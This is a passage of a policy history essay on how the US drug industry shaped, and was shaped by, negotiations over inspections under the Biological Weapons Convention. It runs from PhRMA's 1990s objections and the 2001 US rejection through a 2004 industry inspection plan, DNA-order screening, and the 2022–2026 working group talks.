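An investigation would require an accusation, for instance that the company was secretly setting toxin aside for weapons. Inspectors could visit undeclared sites and look into suspicious outbreaks of disease. Nearly all the states at the talks supported investigations of suspected sites, but Russia opposed investigating outbreaks. An accidental release of anthrax from a secret Soviet military institute at Sverdlovsk had caused such an outbreak in 1979.

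### PhRMA's conditions

On 16 May 1996 PhRMA's executive committee approved a statement that supported the BWC's aims and acknowledged that a protocol could help reduce the threat of biological weapons. PhRMA set out its conditions in a white paper, which Tucker summarised. It wanted inspectors to enter a plant only after someone had alleged a violation, and only if three-quarters of the protocol's governing council voted for the inspection. It also wanted the company to have the final say on what was confidential, and the inspected state to be able to reject individual inspectors.

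In *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, Woollett (1998), then PhRMA's assistant vice president for biologics and biotechnology, insisted on due process and a presumption of innocence. She feared the loss of confidential information, unwarranted damage to companies' reputations, and expensive new regulations.

Due process and the presumption of innocence come from criminal law and suit investigations, which begin with an accusation. A random visit involves no accusation and is closer to a restaurant hygiene inspection. PhRMA's standard did not allow for such visits.

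| Part of the protocol | PhRMA | US position of January 1998 | Chairman's draft of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Accepted | Accepted | Required, but with most drug plants exempt |
| Random visits | Opposed | Opposed | Included |
| Clarification visits | Opposed | Proposed, with no right of refusal | Included |
| Investigations | Accepted, if three-quarters of the council approved | Accepted, if a simple majority approved | Included |

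### Strains, samples and reputations

PhRMA had a sound technical reason to fear for trade secrets. Drug companies grow some of their products in genetically engineered microbes, and Tucker valued the DNA sequences in the microbe that makes human insulin at more than $1 billion. In a law of November 1999, Congress recognised that "one bacterium strain can represent a large proportion of a company's investment". A note printed with Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues' *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (2000) quotes this passage.

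Roger Majak, an assistant secretary at the Commerce Department, argued that biological companies would find it harder than chemical companies to protect their secrets from inspectors. He was speaking at a September 2000 hearing, published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). A chemical company's secret is often a catalyst or technique that staff can keep from inspectors fairly easily, while a biological company's may be the genetic material of a living organism. An inspector who took a sample could grow more of the organism, so Majak considered sampling "out of the question".

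The accounting that inspectors use at chemical plants also doesn't work for microbes, because a large batch can be grown from a tiny quantity. UN inspectors in Iraq had some success tracking culture medium, the nutrients on which bacteria grow. Tucker recounts that they traced 17 tons of imported medium that the Iraqis could not account for. But those inspectors had far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone.

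The value of a strain is a good argument against sampling but a weaker one against visits, because an inspector who only looked around could not copy a strain. The inspector could still learn something useful to a competitor, such as the plant's capacity. The July 1998 draft already left sampling to the company, and the chairman's 2001 draft ruled it out during visits.

Companies' reputations were harder to protect. Majak told the hearing that biological weapons work leaves no reliable signs and that staff can sterilise a modern plant within hours. As a result, cheating is easy to hide and an innocent company has trouble clearing its name.

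Early experience under the CWC was reassuring. Jack Brock of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the same hearing about seven American companies that OPCW inspectors had visited. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity. By their own unaudited figures, an inspection cost between about $6,000 and $107,000. But seven companies is a small sample, and chemical companies run less risk than drug companies of losing a valuable organism or facing a false alarm.

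Rosenberg pointed out in *Allergic Reaction* (2001) that American drug companies already admitted inspectors to their plants from the Food and Drug Administration and from countries that imported their products. She considered these inspections far more intrusive than anything in the protocol. But companies had a stronger reason to accept them, because they needed the regulators' approval to sell their drugs.

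Rosenberg also counted 12 trial visits that other countries had reported during the negotiations. The organisers of all 12 concluded that visits would increase confidence in compliance and that companies could protect their secrets. Most of the trials took place in countries allied to the United States. Many of those countries wanted visits, so the organisers may have been inclined to find that visits worked. The United States submitted no official trial reports, but its Defense Department had conducted a trial visit to an American vaccine facility in October 1995. Susan Koch, a department official, told the hearing that this visit had "underscored" the unique difficulties of inspecting advanced biotechnology.

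### The Russian visit to Pfizer

The industry's distrust of foreign visitors also came from experience. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia signed an agreement to allow visits to one another's biological sites, in response to evidence of the secret Soviet weapons programme. American and British teams visited Russia several times, but their hosts kept them out of suspicious areas. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana.

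Winzoski found in a 2007 Nonproliferation Review article that the State Department had coordinated the visit poorly, and that this made the drug industry warier of international inspections. The three governments had abandoned the arrangement by 1996.

The Russian visit to Indiana was a poor guide to what visits under the protocol would have been like. The visitors represented a government that was itself under suspicion and might have welcomed a chance to embarrass an American company, whereas the protocol would have used an international organisation's permanent staff, working from a written mandate with a time limit. But the Russians came less than a year before the protocol talks began, so when executives first considered the subject, they had a recent example of a government-run visit going badly.

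### The quarrel over clarification visits

For the first three years of the talks, the United States had no agreed position. According to Tucker, the National Security Council wanted some kind of non-challenge visits, while the Departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce opposed random visits and wanted a strict standard of evidence for investigations. PhRMA representatives met the Council's staff in September 1997 and insisted that the government adopt a position that protected their companies' secrets.

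Three cabinet members reached a compromise in January 1998, during a confrontation with Iraq over its weapons. The United States would reject random visits but propose clarification visits that a host country could not refuse. The White House worked this out without consulting PhRMA, and Tucker warned that its bad relations with the trade group could endanger the protocol's ratification.

In Geneva on 9 July 1998, American diplomats presented a paper on clarification visits. On 24 July the presidents of PhRMA, the Biotechnology Industry Organization and the Animal Health Institute wrote to the national security adviser, Sandy Berger, and two other senior officials, urging them to withdraw the paper. Seachrist reported in BioWorld Today that the associations heard nothing for six weeks. American diplomats then put the paper before the full negotiating group.

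The industry called a clarification visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection". A state would need far less evidence to request one than to request a real challenge inspection, yet the company would get much the same bad publicity. Officials had told companies that spring that they had to offer clarification visits to defeat proposals for random ones. But the American paper did not say that clarification visits would replace random ones, and the associations feared that their members would face both. The chairman's 2001 draft contained both.

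An industry source also told Seachrist that clarification visits would encourage companies to declare as little as possible. Some governments wanted the exact number of fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. The source said a plant could not guarantee that number on any given day. This objection is fair, but negotiators could address it by asking for ranges.

The associations preferred detailed declarations and surprise investigations. A state would present its evidence to a tribunal without the suspect's knowledge, and if the tribunal agreed, inspectors would arrive within hours. Industry officials said a violator could defeat a visit scheduled well in advance by flushing the equipment with bleach, and a surprise investigation would leave little time for that. But the plan would work only if another state already had good evidence.

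### A vote to start an investigation or to stop one

States and companies also disagreed about how an investigation should begin. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a three-quarters vote stops it, which negotiators called a red-light system. PhRMA wanted a green-light system, in which an investigation could begin only if three-quarters of the protocol's council voted for it. The United States also wanted a green-light system, but with a simple majority.

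In a council of 40 members, a red-light rule like the CWC's would require 30 votes to stop an investigation, so any 11 members could make sure that it went ahead. PhRMA's rule would require 30 votes to approve one, so any 11 members could prevent it. A country with a dozen loyal allies on the council could therefore have blocked every investigation of its own sites.

PhRMA wanted the vote to depend on probable cause, another standard from criminal law, and assumed that no legitimate plant would meet it. This would have protected companies from frivolous accusations but also made real violations harder to pursue. Edward Lacey, a State Department official, told Congress in July 2001 that detecting a violation takes intelligence from people with direct knowledge of a programme's purpose, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Biological Weapons Convention Protocols* (2002).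 A government might be reluctant to share such intelligence with dozens of others, including governments friendly to the suspect.

By August 2000 PhRMA had largely won the argument for a "green light" procedure, and Klotz and colleagues expected that an investigation would need a council vote to proceed.

### The joint paper of August 2000

Klotz and colleagues wrote their paper as members of two committees that disagreed about visits. One belonged to PhRMA and the other to the Federation of American Scientists, which had long worked for a stronger BWC. The authors included a vaccine manufacturing director at Merck, an employee of Glaxo Wellcome, and Woollett. Rosenberg, who led the Federation's committee, also took part.

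Both sides supported annual declarations and investigations, and wanted managed access to apply whenever inspectors entered a site. The Federation considered non-challenge visits essential, but the industry authors still thought the danger to secrets and reputations outweighed the visits' value.

The two groups left that dispute unresolved and instead proposed what the United States should put in its own law:

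- clear rules on managed access, including its limits and the duties of companies
- a right for site managers, instead of government officials, to decide what inspectors could see at private facilities
- a role for companies in preparing their declarations, which both the company and the government would have to approve
- a chance for industry to comment on proposed inspectors
- a definition of confidential information based on standard commercial agreements

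The authors expected these protections to ease the industry's fears and win more support for the protocol. Site managers know best which details are secret, but a manager who wanted to hide a violation would have the same right to restrict access. A company could also delay a declaration by refusing to approve it. The authors foresaw this second problem and proposed a procedure for settling disagreements.

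The paper is good evidence that PhRMA was still willing to bargain less than a year before the United States rejected the protocol. PhRMA was less willing to argue its case in public, and declined an invitation to the congressional hearing in September 2000. The subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, said he hoped PhRMA would overcome its "timidity".

### European companies

Most European governments, particularly Britain's, wanted random visits and made more effort to involve their companies. Britain organised a meeting for European industry in Brussels in May 1998, and the European Federation of Biotechnology held another in Vienna later that month. At the Brussels meeting, Austria and Britain told companies that each EU country would probably declare tens of facilities, not hundreds.

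According to Rosenberg, European drug and biotechnology companies cooperated with their governments on policies that supported the protocol, although many belonged to the same multinationals as companies in the United States. If commercial risk alone had determined their attitudes, companies with the same owner should have taken much the same view in Europe and the United States. The difference suggests that governments had considerable influence over what companies would accept. But Rosenberg campaigned for the protocol, and some European companies may have cooperated mainly because their governments had already decided in favour of visits.

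### The American statement of 25 July 2001

Tóth issued a compromise text in March 2001 that gave American companies much of what they had asked for. Most drug plants would not have to file declarations. The host country would control access during visits, and inspectors could not take samples. But the text kept random visits, under the new name "randomly selected transparency visits".

The new George W. Bush administration was reviewing its policy and reportedly found 38 serious problems with the text. When the negotiators met again on 23 July, delegates speaking for more than 50 states supported the text as the basis for a final agreement. On 25 July Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told them that the United States could not accept it, even with changes. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a "double rejection", because the United States also refused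 to keep negotiating such an agreement.

Mahley explained the rejection in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He argued that the protocol would not help verify compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would endanger American biodefence work and business secrets. He also objected to some states' demands to end export controls, and said that parts of the text would prevent the United States from ratifying the protocol.

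His concerns about business secrets closely matched PhRMA's. Inspectors might work out a company's market from its production capacity, he said, or learn how its equipment layout made it more efficient. If a company used the permitted protections to hide such things, a competitor or a hostile government might claim it was hiding something worse.

At a press conference that day, Mahley denied that the drug industry's lobbying had caused the decision (*Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He said that all government agencies had weighed the protocol's value against its costs, and that costs to the drug industry were only one component. He added that the industry did not seem opposed to every kind of agreement.

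Mahley had an obvious reason to deny that a lobby had dictated American policy, but independent evidence supports his account. In September 2000 he told Congress that CWC inspections had shown that companies could protect confidential information, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection under the protocol. PhRMA had opposed non-challenge visits since 1996, so its position cannot explain why the government became so much more pessimistic within a year. The change of administration is a better explanation, although Mahley denied that it mattered and said he had made the same objections under President Clinton.

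The industry was also fairly quiet at the time of the final decision. Rosenberg wrote shortly beforehand that the industry's associations were "lying low" and had not taken a position on Tóth's text.

### Secret biodefence work

The US government also had its own secrets to protect. Koch told Congress that the Defense Department planned to spend well over $5 billion on defences against chemical and biological weapons between 2002 and 2007. She did not want declarations to reveal gaps in those defences. Mahley said in his July speech that the United States had more at risk than any other participant because it had the largest biodefence programme.

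Some of the work was especially sensitive. In 2001, the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment. Officials described these projects as defensive, but other countries could have replied that the BWC bans germ bombs whatever the builder's intentions.

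Winzoski concludes that the Defense Department and the CIA both had reasons to oppose a system that might expose such research. This shows a motive but does not prove that the two agencies decided the outcome. The negotiating record strengthens the case. According to Rosenberg, American negotiators insisted on loopholes that limited which biodefence facilities countries would have to declare. Borrie had been an arms control negotiator for New Zealand, which supported random visits. In *The Limits of Modest Progress* (2006), he recalled that American officials publicly stressed the draft's weakness and the danger to business secrets, but clearly also wanted to shield biodefence activities.

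### Whether the protocol could catch cheats

Many American officials doubted that any protocol could verify the BWC. Lacey told Congress that an army would need many tons of a chemical agent but only pounds of a biological one. A violator could make that amount in a small space inside an ordinary building, with no outward sign of the work.

Mahley also estimated that thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of American facilities could be relevant to the BWC. Dando's much lower figures are compatible with this, since they cover only the sites that countries would have had to declare. Mahley concluded that countries would declare an almost random selection of relevant sites, and that inspectors would visit a random sample of those. Most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be making weapons.

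Rosenberg replied that the protocol was meant to make cheating harder and riskier, and that no one had ever claimed it would detect every violation. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought that a violator would prefer to hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If inspectors might visit that plant, the violator would have to build another one and keep its existence secret.

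MacEachin's argument is persuasive for countries that would have used declared plants, but not for a government that already planned to build a secret facility, the case American officials considered more likely. The long gaps between visits would also have weakened deterrence, though a government with much to lose might have been unwilling to take even a small risk.

Rosenberg also complained that the United States had caused much of the weakness it criticised. It had insisted on a ban on taking samples during visits and on letting the host country control access. In 2001 it also opposed declarations by any production plants other than vaccine factories, then objected that the text left out relevant facilities. Mahley answered that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and had concluded that even these would not produce accurate or complete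 information.

The belief that the BWC was unverifiable predated PhRMA's campaign. Mahley told reporters that the United States had held this view consistently since 1991, five years before PhRMA's executive committee adopted its position on the protocol.

### Opposition from other states

Other countries besides the United States resisted strong inspections. Borrie mentions China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan as countries that wanted as little verification as possible. Pakistan wanted zones that inspectors could not enter. Russia tried to restrict the BWC's ban through narrow definitions. Both Russia and Japan, an American ally, opposed random visits.

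Some developing countries made demands that the United States would probably never have accepted. They wanted the Australia Group to stop controlling exports to members of the protocol, and one delegation asked to delete all references to confidential business information. The talks required consensus, so they could have failed over these demands even if the United States had supported Tóth's text.

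It is hard to know how many of the states that endorsed the text in July 2001 wanted it. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that some delegates suspected certain countries of endorsing it to "score cheap points", because they expected the United States to take the blame for rejecting it.

Borrie thought it wrong to hold the United States solely or even largely responsible. The other countries could in principle have continued without it, but they chose not to, partly because many doubted the value of a system that left out the United States and its large biotechnology industry. In December 2001 the Bush administration went further and demanded that members formally end the negotiating group's mandate.

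### How much the industry was to blame

Winzoski finds that the industry's demands to protect trade secrets, particularly through managed access, helped to weaken the proposed inspections, which gave American officials more reason to doubt that the protocol would work. But she places most of the responsibility on the government, which mishandled the Pfizer visit and had its own research to hide. She argues that any industry will try to minimise regulation, and that it is the job of governments to decide what is in the national interest.

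Susan Wright and David Wallace emphasized the industry more in "Varieties of Secrets and Secret Varieties" (Politics and the Life Sciences, 2000). They described how secrecy had grown in commercial biotechnology and treated companies' demands for secrecy as a serious obstacle to a strong protocol. They wrote more than a year before the United States rejected the protocol, so their argument applies to the weakening of the draft and cannot show who was responsible for the rejection.

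The evidence favours Winzoski's account of the final decision. The US government had doubted verification since 1991, wanted to protect secret research, and would not give up export controls. It would have had all of these objections even if PhRMA had never taken an interest in the talks.

The industry's effect on the text is clearer but still hard to separate from the government's. The CWC also has managed access, so that alone cannot have ruined the protocol. The 2001 text went further by letting the host country control access, which was close to PhRMA's demand for the final say on confidential information. This rule also suited the Defense Department. Rosenberg accused officials of encouraging the industry's criticism and using it "as a shield" for concerns of their own that they preferred not to state.

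PhRMA's opposition would probably have mattered most if the United States had signed the protocol, because the Senate would then have had to approve it. The CWC had passed the Senate with only seven votes to spare, even though the main industry it regulated supported it.

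## What biotechnology firms accepted after 2001

After the United States rejected the BWC protocol in July 2001, American drug and biotechnology companies no longer had to worry about treaty inspections. In 2004, a group of industry scientists nevertheless proposed inspections longer than the visits in the rejected text, but their plan was never adopted. Companies that make DNA to order did begin to check their customers, at first without being legally required to.

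### The 2004 inspection plan

In March and June 2004 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, brought together 14 people with long careers in industry. They included a microbiologist from AstraZeneca, a former director of strategic microbiology at GlaxoSmithKline, and two former weapons inspectors who had worked in Iraq. Will Carpenter, who had led the CMA's work on the CWC, also took part. Inside Defense reported the release of their plan on 17 November.

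CSIS's *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004) says that officials and executives had accepted, without any supporting data, the claim that no one could verify the BWC. It compares this to marketing a drug without clinical trials. Its expert group had earlier given the 2001 text a D and agreed with the US government that it was poor, but wanted to fix it.

The group first had to decide which sites to inspect. The BWC bans the development of biological weapons but not research, and the two often take place in the same building. The group treated scale-up, when scientists begin to grow an organism in larger volumes, as the start of development. A development site would qualify for inspection if it worked with a listed dangerous agent or a close relative and grew at least 10<sup>13</sup> cells of it in total, roughly the capacity of a 10-litre fermenter. The group counted total output because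 a limit on tank size would have missed sites that worked in many small batches. It also wanted to include agricultural, food and enzyme companies with the same capabilities, although the protocol's drafters had generally meant to exempt food makers.

| | Draft protocol of 2001 | Industry experts' plan of 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Information declared in advance | Extensive | Minimal |
| Notice | 2 weeks | 1 week |
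| Inspectors | 4 | 6 to 8 |
| Time on site | 2 days | About 5 days, or longer if needed |
| First tour of the site | 2 hours | At least 1 day |

Before arriving, the inspectors would read the company's patents, scientific papers and press coverage to work out what a plant of its kind should look like. On site they would look for anything that did not fit, such as far more capacity than the declared product needed or an employee who could not describe his own job. They would examine the plant's collection of microbe strains, take a sample of the final product, interview staff, and compare different records of the same work. The experts expected that anyone hiding a weapons programme would leave inconsistencies in the paperwork.

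This reliance on records partly answers Roger Majak's point that staff can sterilise a modern plant within hours. Cleaning a fermenter does not change the purchase orders for what went into it. A government could forge the records, but it would have to forge many of them consistently and prepare its staff for questions.

### How the plan differed from PhRMA's position

PhRMA wanted inspectors to enter a plant only after an accusation. A company could also invite inspectors to familiarise themselves with its site, but these visits would not count as monitoring. The 2004 group proposed routine inspections of companies assumed to be innocent. Each inspection would include taking one product sample, although Majak had told Congress that sampling was out of the question.

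PhRMA and the experts both worried about companies' reputations. PhRMA feared that any visit could leave a company under suspicion. The experts thought short visits were especially risky, because inspectors might report that a plant could make biological weapons and that they had been unable to rule out that it was doing so. The experts wanted visits with enough people and time to clear an honest company completely. This is a good argument against the two-day visits in the 2001 text, but it depends on five days being enough, which only trials could establish.

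The plan protected trade secrets in several ways. Inspectors would sign the company's confidentiality agreement. The company could black out information unrelated to the treaty, cover a limited amount of equipment, and ban cameras. Inspectors would normally check strains by reading labels, and most of the documents they read would be no more than a year old.

The experts found at least 16 similarities between their trials and inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA was stricter in several respects, since it did not let companies cover equipment and could ask for any document in their archives. But it usually sent two people for two or three days, while a trial delegation could have ten or more members and stay for about five days. The FDA also inspected only manufacturing sites, so the comparison is less reassuring for development sites, where a company may keep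 the secrets of products it has not yet sold.

### Whether any trial took place

The group wanted to begin at a manufacturing plant, where inspectors would only have to confirm that the company was making its declared product. Trials at development sites would follow. In later rounds the organisers would plant false evidence of weapons work and ask the hosts to withhold documents or deny access, to test whether inspectors could cope with an uncooperative site. The host company could stay anonymous and put its own observer on the inspection team. Someone from the chemical industry who had taken part in the CWC trials would also observe.

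No company had hosted one of these trials when CSIS published the plan. Two years later, the Arms Control Association's *Verification and the BWC* still described them as a recommendation. A 1999 law had required the US government to test on-site inspections, but the Clinton and Bush administrations both ignored it.

Companies had little incentive to host a trial. James Poupard, one of the 14 experts, said they had "nothing to gain and everything to lose." Chemical companies had influenced the CWC's rules by helping to test them, but with the protocol dead, biotechnology companies could not do the same. George Pierce, another member of the group, thought the trade associations were in denial about inspections, which he expected sooner or later.

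The plan shows that experienced people in the industry considered routine inspections technically workable, but it is much weaker evidence that their companies would have accepted them. Several of the experts had retired or moved to universities, and the group did not speak for PhRMA or the Biotechnology Industry Organization, neither of which had embraced inspections. The Arms Control Association considered the work a serious challenge to the belief that the BWC is inherently unverifiable. However, the experts' central claim, that skilled inspectors could tell a legitimate plant from a disguised weapons plant, remained a hypothesis.

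### Screening DNA orders

Many biotechnology projects begin with an order for custom DNA or RNA, which a specialist company makes and ships to the laboratory. The company can screen the order before filling it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes this screening as a review of both the order and the customer.

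The sequence check compares the requested genetic code with the code of organisms and toxins that governments regulate. The customer check covers who is buying and whether they have a legitimate use for the product. A vaccine laboratory's order for part of a dangerous virus might raise a concern at the first check, which the company could resolve at the second by confirming what the laboratory does. If the company is not satisfied, it can refuse the sale.

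Several manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to apply a common screening protocol. The US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance for the whole industry in 2010 and broadened it in 2023. By the consortium's own estimate, its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Companies can stay out of the consortium or leave it.

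Screening avoids most of what PhRMA disliked about the protocol. The company's own staff do the checking, no foreign inspector enters the building, and the seller can keep the details of an order private. The secrets most at risk belong to the customer, who has already shared them by placing the order. Screening is meant to stop customers from misusing products, while the visits PhRMA opposed were meant to deter governments from running weapons programmes, so companies that accept screening have not accepted a substitute for treaty inspections.

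Companies apply the checks unevenly, and lists of known agents are a poor guide to new or engineered sequences, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. It suggests using AI models to estimate what an unfamiliar sequence would do, and having a person review the most worrying orders.

Better detection could also mean more false alarms, because nearly all customers are legitimate. If one order in 100,000 is dangerous and a model wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, the company would have to investigate about 1,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one it received. It would need either a very accurate model or many reviewers.

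### Why a company might want a legal duty to screen

A company that screens orders has to pay for software and for scientists to review doubtful ones, and it loses some customers who do not want to wait or answer questions. A less careful rival avoids these costs. If two companies each earn $20 on a $200 order before screening, and screening costs $10, the company that screens gives up half its profit. Its rival can keep the extra $10 or cut its price to win customers.

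A law that applied to both companies would remove this advantage, so a company that already screens may support one for commercial reasons as well as for safety. AI companies that call for binding rules may have a similar motive. The CMA took a comparable position in 1991, when it asked for wider chemical inspections that would also have covered its members' foreign competitors.

The argument has limits, because a national law does not bind a foreign seller unless the government also controls imports. Strict rules in one country could therefore move some business elsewhere. A screening system is also a heavier expense for a small company with few orders. Large companies might welcome a rule partly for that reason, as Donald Rumsfeld had suggested in the CWC debate.

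### Rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

American policy has mostly relied on conditions attached to research funding. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for federally funded institutions to use only suppliers with strong screening. It also called for enforcing the requirement instead of relying on companies' own statements that they complied.

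Such a rule gives companies a commercial reason to screen, because they would otherwise lose publicly funded customers. It does not directly require anyone to screen. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, introduced in Congress in 2023, would have required screening, but it did not pass.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance for sellers and buyers in October 2024. The European Commission went further in December 2025, proposing a European Biotech Act that included legal duties for companies that sell synthetic DNA and other sensitive biotechnology products. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

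The chemical industry's duties began in a treaty, the CWC, which national laws then applied to companies. In DNA synthesis, companies wrote the first common screening rules themselves, governments endorsed screening in guidance, and proposals for binding law came later. By then, many of the companies a law would cover had already paid for screening, which probably made a legal duty easier for them to accept.

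### The BWC talks since 2022

BWC members went two decades without negotiating on verification. The United States, which had ended the earlier talks, helped reopen the subject in 2021. Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins proposed a working group that year, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on BWC meetings. The treaty's ninth review conference set up a group in 2022.

The group's mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and allows for legally binding measures. The group can decide only by consensus. Its measures must also support economic and technological development and avoid "any negative impacts", so the mandate already gives companies some protection. It also leaves in place the earlier mandate for the protocol negotiations, which the Bush administration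 had tried to end.

The review conference urged the group to finish before the end of 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reported that the December 2025 session closed without a final report. The group added a session in February 2026, which opened with few significant advances, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026).

By the end of the next session, on 21 August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, at least informally. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) attributes this figure to the small UN unit that supports the treaty. The figure overstates how close the report is to completion, because the remaining text includes some of the oldest disputes. Delegates can also withdraw their agreement to any paragraph until they adopt the whole report. On the first day of the August session, some governments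 declined to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks.

Export controls are among the hardest subjects, as they were in 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing split between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and others that want to keep the right to refuse transfers.

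The group has one session left, which UNODA lists for 7 to 11 December 2026. Its report would then go to the next review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that the whole process risked "imploding" if they failed. Individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. The Protocol would suit investigations of alleged use, but it does not ban production.

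### What the draft says about verification

The draft report recommends another open-ended working group, this time on compliance and verification alone. It does not contain an inspection system. The immediate result will be more talks, even if delegates adopt the report in December and the 2027 conference approves it.

Delegates did settle much of what the new group would discuss. On 21 August they accepted a Dutch compromise based on the BWC's first article, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The group would consider prohibited activities, biological agents and toxins (including their quantities), and equipment and means of delivery. The Dutch facilitator said he had kept the wording general to avoid prescribing too much of the experts' discussion. The compromise does not commit anyone to declarations or visits.

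Governments still disagreed over whether any future arrangements could be legally binding. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally binding", and India wanted any verification arrangements to apply equally to all members. CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two countries that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the report.

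The October 2025 draft also encouraged voluntary transparency activities, which governments would organise and pay for themselves. It called for a platform to collect lessons from these activities and stated that they were not a substitute for verification. A government that found a willing company could use such an activity to try out the 2004 inspection plan.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI verification system for the BWC, but he gave few details. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, such a system could not create verification powers that members have not agreed to, but it could help people analyse the reports that governments file each year and compare them with public data on purchases, patents and scientific papers. The 2004 experts wanted inspectors to study similar public information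 before a visit, whereas this system could work without a visit.

Companies would avoid the risks of admitting inspectors this way, though an unusual purchase could still draw attention to them. The data are also patchy. In 2025, 113 members submitted their annual reports, but 74 of them restricted access to the reports. A system that relied on public information would lead mostly to questions about open, wealthy countries. Donald Mahley had made a similar complaint about the protocol's visits.

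### The industry's part in the talks

Drug and biotechnology companies have had little visible part in the recent disputes. Guthrie recorded no statement by PhRMA or any other industry association in his account of the August 2026 session. He described arguments between governments over export controls, funding, consensus and the wording on verification.

The draft would not require a company to declare anything or admit anyone, so an association would gain little by opposing it. The industry's low profile therefore doesn't show that it now accepts inspections. The CMA, too, adopted its formal policy on the CWC only once inspections of private plants had become a serious prospect. Drug companies would face a similar decision only if the proposed new group started drafting rules for visits to their plants.

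## Why the two industries pulled in different directions

PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization both supported ratification of the CWC in 1997, although PhRMA was already resisting non-challenge visits under the BWC protocol. The White House's working group on the CWC named both associations as supporters in *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a sheet republished by the Federation of American Scientists. A general dislike of treaties therefore can't explain the drug industry's resistance in the biological talks.

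The CWC even included routine inspections without any accusation and challenge inspections that went ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council voted to stop them, both of which PhRMA rejected for biology. PhRMA had adopted its position on the protocol in 1996, so it held both views at once.

Drug companies had little to lose by supporting the CWC. Routine inspections would mostly affect CMA members, and the White House thought most challenge inspections would involve military sites. The CWC's text was also final by 1997, while the protocol was still a draft that objections could change. The White House sheet was campaign material and did not include either association's reasons, so it is hard to know which of these considerations mattered most.

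### Comparing the two cases

| Factor | Chemical companies and the CWC | Drug companies and the BWC protocol | How well it explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of the banned weapons | None by the large companies | None | Not at all, since the cases are alike |
| Checking by quantity | Often possible | Rarely possible | Well for governments, indirectly for companies |
| Secrets at risk in a visit | Mostly production methods | Valuable microbes and new products | Fairly well |
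| Cost of a false accusation | Bad publicity | Bad publicity that is harder to answer | Plausibly, but the evidence is weak |
| Cost of staying out | Lost trade | No settled penalty | Well for ratification, poorly for earlier decisions |
| Government secrecy | Sensitive military sites | Biodefence laboratories | Well for governments, less well for companies |

Neither industry was protecting a market in the banned weapons. The large American chemical companies had refused to supply the Army's binary programme. The US government had decided to end its biological weapons programmes before it signed the BWC, according to the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). The lack of a market probably made both bans easier to accept, but it cannot explain why the industries later disagreed about inspections.

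A biological arsenal can be far smaller than a chemical one. Tucker wrote that a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria could make an effective weapon, and that a 50-litre fermenter could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks. *The Expansion of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Paris, 2002) cites an estimate that 100 kilograms of anthrax released upwind of Washington could kill between 130,000 and three million people. Inspectors could easily overlook a few missing kilograms at a vaccine plant, whereas at a chemical plant they can look for missing tonnes.

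This technical difference mattered more directly to governments, which wanted to catch violators, than to companies, but it also helped PhRMA's case. PhRMA argued in a white paper that visits to declared plants were unlikely to detect or deter violations and would probably be costly for the plants. Companies have more reason to refuse an inspection that risks exposing their secrets if they also doubt it will work.

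PhRMA said drug companies had far more valuable information to lose than makers of commodity chemicals. The claim was self-interested, but the CWC hearings give it some support. Dixie Chemical's testimony suggests that secrecy mattered within the chemical industry too, although one company is weak evidence. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the protocol's final months, because the 2001 text ruled out sampling during visits. Secrecy also does not explain why European drug companies were more cooperative.

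PhRMA feared that hostile states would request visits to harass American companies, perhaps in retaliation for a challenge inspection. An accusation would have been hard to disprove. But no visits ever took place under the protocol, so the evidence for this risk is mainly what companies said they feared. PhRMA also supported the CWC, which suggests that it could tolerate some risk of a false accusation.

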